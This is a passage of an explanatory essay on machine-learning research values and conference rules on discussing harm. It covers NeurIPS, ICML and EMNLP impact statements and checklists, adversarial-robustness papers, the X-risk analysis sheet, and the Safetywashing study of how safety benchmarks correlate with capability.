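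Birhane draws a stronger conclusion in the announcement from Trinity College Dublin, describing "pervasive and normalised surveillance" in contrast to the usual view that only a small part of the field is harmful. The numbers support "pervasive" only under the broad definition, but they support "normalised" somewhat better. Among institutions with at least ten papers that patents cite, 74% had most of those papers cited in surveillance patents, so the pattern isn't confined to a few companies. But that result depends on the same list of words.

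### What nobody has recounted

Performance ranks high with every method. It ranks first in the hand-read papers and is among the values authors stress most in the vision abstracts. The classifiers that detect it were also the most reliable in the team's own trial. Novelty and generalization also recur, but the evidence for them is weaker.

None of the later studies scores whether authors justify their work by a societal need or mention possible harm. The findings that 68% of papers never mention a societal need and 98% never mention harm therefore still depend on the original annotators' judgments. The later studies don't directly test the argument that the leading values concentrate power, either. Kalluri and colleagues come closest. They name the institutions whose papers feed into surveillance patents, with Microsoft first, but don't test whether a preference for accuracy or efficiency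 put those institutions ahead. The original annotation scheme and all its labels are public, so a new team could start by rescoring the same 100 papers.

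## Conference rules on discussing harm, and norms for safety research

Neither conference had asked researchers to discuss harm when the papers in Birhane and colleagues' sample were published. NeurIPS first required it in 2020, and the newest papers in the sample date from 2019. The finding that 98 of the 100 papers never mention harm therefore describes what researchers did when they weren't asked to discuss it. It doesn't show that they would have refused to discuss harm if asked, or that they had nothing to say about it.

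### The rules since 2020

In 2018, Hecht and colleagues proposed that computer scientists discuss both the harmful and beneficial consequences of their work whenever they submit a paper. NeurIPS took up the idea two years later and required authors to add a statement covering both, which didn't count towards the page limit. Those with very theoretical work could write that the question was not applicable.

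NeurIPS was less clear about what would happen to a paper with worrying implications. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that the conference's FAQ ruled out rejection based solely on the statement, while its call for papers allowed rejection "for ethical considerations". *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues) says that a paper could not be rejected on ethical grounds alone until 2021. If people who study the policy describe it differently, many authors probably didn't know whether their papers could be rejected on ethical grounds.

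In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist of questions on research practice, including whether authors had discussed possible negative impacts. As in 2020, ordinary reviewers could flag a paper for a second review by ethics specialists, and the organisers could now clearly reject it on ethical grounds. The organisers called the process "educational, not prohibitive".

NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but not a separate section on impact. Authors may discuss harm anywhere in the paper, but the discussion counts toward the page limit, so in the main text it shares nine pages with experiments and proofs. In its code of ethics, the conference asks authors to consider safety and security as well as discrimination, surveillance and the environment, and bars research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026)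 says that their role is advisory and that it rejects papers only in rare cases, for gross violations of the code.

ICML has kept the impact statement, which doesn't count towards the eight-page limit. Under ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors must make a reasonable effort to identify risks "directly associated" with their methods, data or applications, but they need not deal comprehensively with speculative uses of general-purpose methods. Reviewers rate each paper from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, but don't rate its discussion of negative impact. Instead, they write "yes" if the discussion is adequate and suggest improvements if it isn't. They can also mark a paper down overall for ethical problems that its authors leave unaddressed.

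### What authors did when asked

Researchers have since studied how authors responded at NeurIPS and at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing. ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for conferences in that field, says its checklist is largely based on the 2021 NeurIPS checklist.

| Papers | Rule on discussing harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers, up to 2019 | None | 2% mention possible harm |
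| All accepted NeurIPS papers, 2020 | Statement required | 90% make some attempt at a statement |
| All accepted NeurIPS papers, 2021 | Statement encouraged | 33% include a statement |
| EMNLP main-track papers, 2025 | Checklist question | About 47% report discussing risks |

The rows measure different things, since a statement may describe only benefits. But the drop at NeurIPS from 90% to 33% in a single year is far too large for that difference to explain. Most authors stopped writing about impact once they no longer had to.

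Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements from 2020. They counted any statement over 60 words as an attempt and read the 361 shorter ones by hand. They classed 185 of these as opt-outs and counted another 29, which were ambiguous, as attempts. The statements averaged 169 words. The shortest was "Not applicable", and the longest, in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3, was 4,337 words.

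Whether authors wrote a statement depended more on their subject than on their employer. About a quarter of authors in theory and optimization opted out, compared with 2% in applications. Papers written entirely by academics had a slightly higher opt-out rate (11%) than those with company authors. Statements in computer vision papers averaged 166 words, although Kalluri and colleagues later traced many papers in that field to surveillance patents. Statements in language-processing papers averaged 223 words, even without GPT-3's.

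NeurIPS had asked authors to discuss both good and bad consequences, but their statements emphasised the good more. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" per statement and 3.6 of "negative", and about twice as many synonyms of "strength" as of "limitation". These word counts can't distinguish a social harm from a technical drawback.

Nanayakkara and colleagues examined that distinction by reading 300 randomly chosen statements from the same year and grouping passages by theme until new statements added little. Some authors were specific. One team worked through the consequences of its method for parole decisions, and another discussed the environmental impact of the models it had already trained. Others named a broad area such as crowdsourcing without explaining what would change there, or described a technical effect such as greater robustness without saying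 why it mattered to anyone outside the field.

Liu and colleagues searched every paper accepted in 2021 for phrases such as "societal impact" and found statements in 768. They analysed a random sample of 231 of these.

| What authors did in their statement | Share of 231 |
|---|---|
| Discussed positive impacts, though the conference asked about negative ones | 36% |
| Warned about misuse or use in the wrong setting | 18% |
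| Warned about malicious users | 14% |
| Proposed a way to reduce the harm | 11% |
| Wrote that theoretical work has no societal impact | 8% |
| Carried out a way to reduce the harm | 2% |

Authors also often shifted responsibility for possible harms elsewhere. Some told practitioners to take care, without explaining how. Others argued that their paper only shared the problems of its subfield. One team wrote that clustering methods in general raise issues of fairness and privacy, and that it did not expect its own work to add any. That may well be true of each paper, but if all researchers in a subfield rely on this argument, none of them has to address the problems they share.

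### The checklist at EMNLP

The most recent evidence comes from EMNLP 2025, which published authors' completed checklists with their papers. For *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) used a language model to extract 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. They checked 71 papers by hand and found three errors.

Jinnath and Zhao's headline figure is that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. Authors were asked "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" and could answer yes, no or not applicable. Jinnath and Zhao report 223 explanations for a "no" among the 1,809 main-track papers, or about 12%, so most of the 53% probably chose "not applicable". That answer would dismiss a risk if the paper presented a system for imitating voices, but it might be right for a paper on the grammar of an extinct language. Some of the 47%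 who answered yes pointed to a limitations section that covers only technical matters, so not all of those answers are reliable either.

The study is also inconsistent about how many checklists contradict themselves. Jinnath and Zhao give 6% in their abstract, but their detailed results show 281 of the main-track checklists, or 15.5%, and 18.1% in Findings, the conference's second tier. Typically, researchers answer that their project used no datasets or software, then answer that the paper documents them. Mistakes like this suggest haste, and reviewers who see "no" to the first question may skip the rest.

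When main-track authors answered "no" to a question, about 45% of their explanations were empty or no more than ten words long. Jinnath and Zhao treat these as inadequate, but length is a poor test, because "We release no data or models" fully answers a question about licences in six words. Their proposed minimum word count could make matters worse by encouraging padding, especially now that a language model can write a plausible paragraph in seconds. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) describes a NeurIPS experiment that used such models to help authors with the conference's checklist.

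### Formula or reflection

Critics of compulsory statements can point to several findings. In a small survey of 50 researchers, cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues, Grace Abuhamad and Claudel Rheault found that respondents saw the 2020 statement as a "burden" and that most spent less than two hours on it. Liu and colleagues found that papers repeatedly named the same few dangers, such as deepfakes and surveillance. Checklists also give authors an incentive to answer "yes". According to Jinnath and Zhao, an earlier study of 10,405 submissions found higher acceptance rates for papers with more "yes" answers, and some authors had given the same answer to every question.

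But the mandate can't be the only reason the statements were thin, because they were no better when they became voluntary in 2021. The third who still wrote one rarely proposed a remedy, and statements in the main text had a median length of 113 words, compared with 136 the year before.

Supporters of the mandate can point out that three quarters of theorists wrote something even though NeurIPS had told them they could opt out. Ashurst and colleagues also found that some authors used the statement to investigate ethical problems thoroughly, and warn against judging the idea by its first year, when authors had little guidance and few examples.

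There is better evidence that authors respond when a person raises a specific problem. Liu and colleagues read 96 ethics reviews of 50 papers from 2021. Reviewers asked for additions in two thirds of them and for removals in 6%, and every author who replied was open to at least some of the suggestions. One team explained that it had used 80 Million Tiny Images, a photograph collection its makers had withdrawn, "simply because" an earlier paper had, and agreed to replace it. A general question about societal impact might not have revealed this problem.

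These authors had reason to be agreeable, since the organisers had not yet decided on their papers. The reviews of another 215 papers, all rejected, are not public, so outsiders can't tell how those exchanges went. None of the studies follows authors into their next project to see whether they formed a habit of reflection. The evidence supports asking authors about harm, because so few raise it unasked, but it supports ethics review more strongly than it supports a longer form.

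### Robustness papers with a score of zero

Safety research is a useful test of what the original harm score measures. Twelve of the 100 papers, all from 2018 or 2019, deal mainly with adversarial robustness, a model's ability to stay correct on inputs altered to fool it. For example, an attacker might change a few pixels so that a system misreads an image. Most of these researchers were trying to prevent or understand such errors, and all twelve papers have a 0 for negative potential in the list at the end of the study.

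That score measures whether authors discuss harm their own work might do, not whether the work prevents harm. A paper that made every self-driving car safer would get a 0 if its authors discussed only the technical results. The study also does not treat robustness as worthless. It includes "Robustness" among its labels for values, and Birhane and colleagues suggest that the field could take "success" to mean "increasingly safe, consensual, or participatory" machine learning.

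The robustness papers differ slightly from the rest on the other score. In the printed list, seven of the twelve at least state a societal need, compared with nine of the other 41 papers from the same two years. Only one of the seven is scored as justifying the connection between its work and that need. The numbers are small, and the list seems to contain the team's older scores, but they suggest that robustness researchers often mentioned a societal need without justifying how their work related to it.

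It is clearly fair to expect some of the twelve papers to discuss harm as well. One presents attacks on systems whose inner workings the attacker can't see, and another breaks other researchers' defences. Security researchers have long argued that publishing an attack helps defenders, but a paper that relies on this argument should make it explicitly and discuss who could use the attack in the meantime. Even a pure defence can do harm, because a method that makes face-recognition systems harder to fool also works for a government that uses them to track protesters.

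Authors discussed possible harms once NeurIPS asked them to. Liu and colleagues quote a 2021 statement from a team working on verification, which means proving that a network behaves as intended. The team explains that exposing a flaw can help people repair it and can also help an adversary exploit it. One sentence like that would have raised any of the twelve papers above the lowest score.

### Safety as distinct from capability

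One of the twelve is by Dan Hendrycks, Kimin Lee and Mantas Mazeika, who showed that first training a model on a large general dataset (pre-training) can improve robustness. The annotators gave the paper the lowest scores for harm and societal need. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika published *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, which sets out how researchers should examine their work's effect on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe.

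They propose that authors fill in a sheet of questions. Authors first explain how their work would reduce such risks, either directly, by removing a particular hazard, or indirectly, for example by improving the field's safety culture. They then say whether the work improves safety more than it improves general capabilities, the broad abilities that make a model better at almost everything. Authors also have to describe a way their work could bring the danger closer.

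The second part is unusual because it treats an ordinary technical success as a possible drawback. Suppose one method halves the rate at which attackers fool a model and leaves its other abilities unchanged, while another achieves the same reduction by making the model better at everything. Hendrycks and Mazeika would prefer the first, since developers have commercial reasons to pursue the second anyway. Their own paper on pre-training would be hard to judge by this standard, because pre-training is also one of the main ways to build more capable models.

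Two years later, Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, turned this distinction into a measurement in *Safetywashing* (2024). They took the scores of many language models on standard capability tests and reduced them to one number per model, using principal component analysis, a technique that finds the single scale along which the models differ most. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark ranked the models in the same order, using Spearman's rank correlation:

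ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models are in the same order on both lists except that the top two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.9. A value near 1 means a developer could move up the safety ranking just by building a more capable model.

Many safety benchmarks were found to correlate strongly with capability. Presenting capability gains as progress on safety is called "safetywashing". The property a benchmark measures can still matter when the correlation is high, since people are better off with a model that repeats fewer falsehoods, whatever caused the improvement. But a high correlation weakens the case for crediting that improvement to safety research. The correlation depends on which models are included and can change as developers train them differently.

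### Where the two agendas meet

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* and the published version of Birhane and colleagues' study both came out in June 2022. Birhane and colleagues care about people whom existing systems already harm or ignore, and about who holds power over the technology, while Hendrycks and Mazeika are concerned with disasters that could affect everyone. Neither paper builds on the other, so any link between them is an inference from their aims.

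Like Hendrycks and Mazeika, Birhane and colleagues object that researchers treat a better score as its own justification. Birhane and colleagues observe that researchers use "progress" and "improvement" as synonyms for performance. *Safetywashing* in effect tests whether "safety" is becoming another synonym. Both groups are also wary of efficiency, which Birhane and colleagues associate with powerful actors scaling up and Hendrycks and Mazeika list among the general capabilities.

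The two approaches would lead to different judgments of a paper such as *Cross-lingual Language Model Pretraining*, in which Alexis Conneau and Guillaume Lample extend language models to more languages. It is one of only three papers in the printed list with the top score for societal need. On the X-risk sheet, the work would count mainly as a gain in general capability, and Conneau and Lample would have to show that it did more for safety. A rule that discouraged such work could leave speakers of neglected languages with worse tools because of a risk they had no part in assessing.

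The conflict over access to models is harder to resolve. People who fear catastrophic misuse often want developers to restrict their most dangerous models. But if only a few companies may hold those models, power becomes more concentrated, which is what Birhane and colleagues object to. NeurIPS tries to accommodate both sides in its code of ethics, asking authors to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards that control their use, and also to give outsiders enough access to examine the work. It doesn't explain what authors should do when they can't do both.

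ICML's exemption for speculative uses of general-purpose methods causes problems for both agendas. Many of the most cited papers introduce such methods, and their social effects come from thousands of later uses. The exemption is reasonable for an individual author, who can't foresee all of those uses. But it lets researchers who develop the field's most influential tools say the least about power and catastrophic risk, unless the conference asks a question they can answer, such as what the method makes cheaper or easier and who is in a position to take advantage of it.
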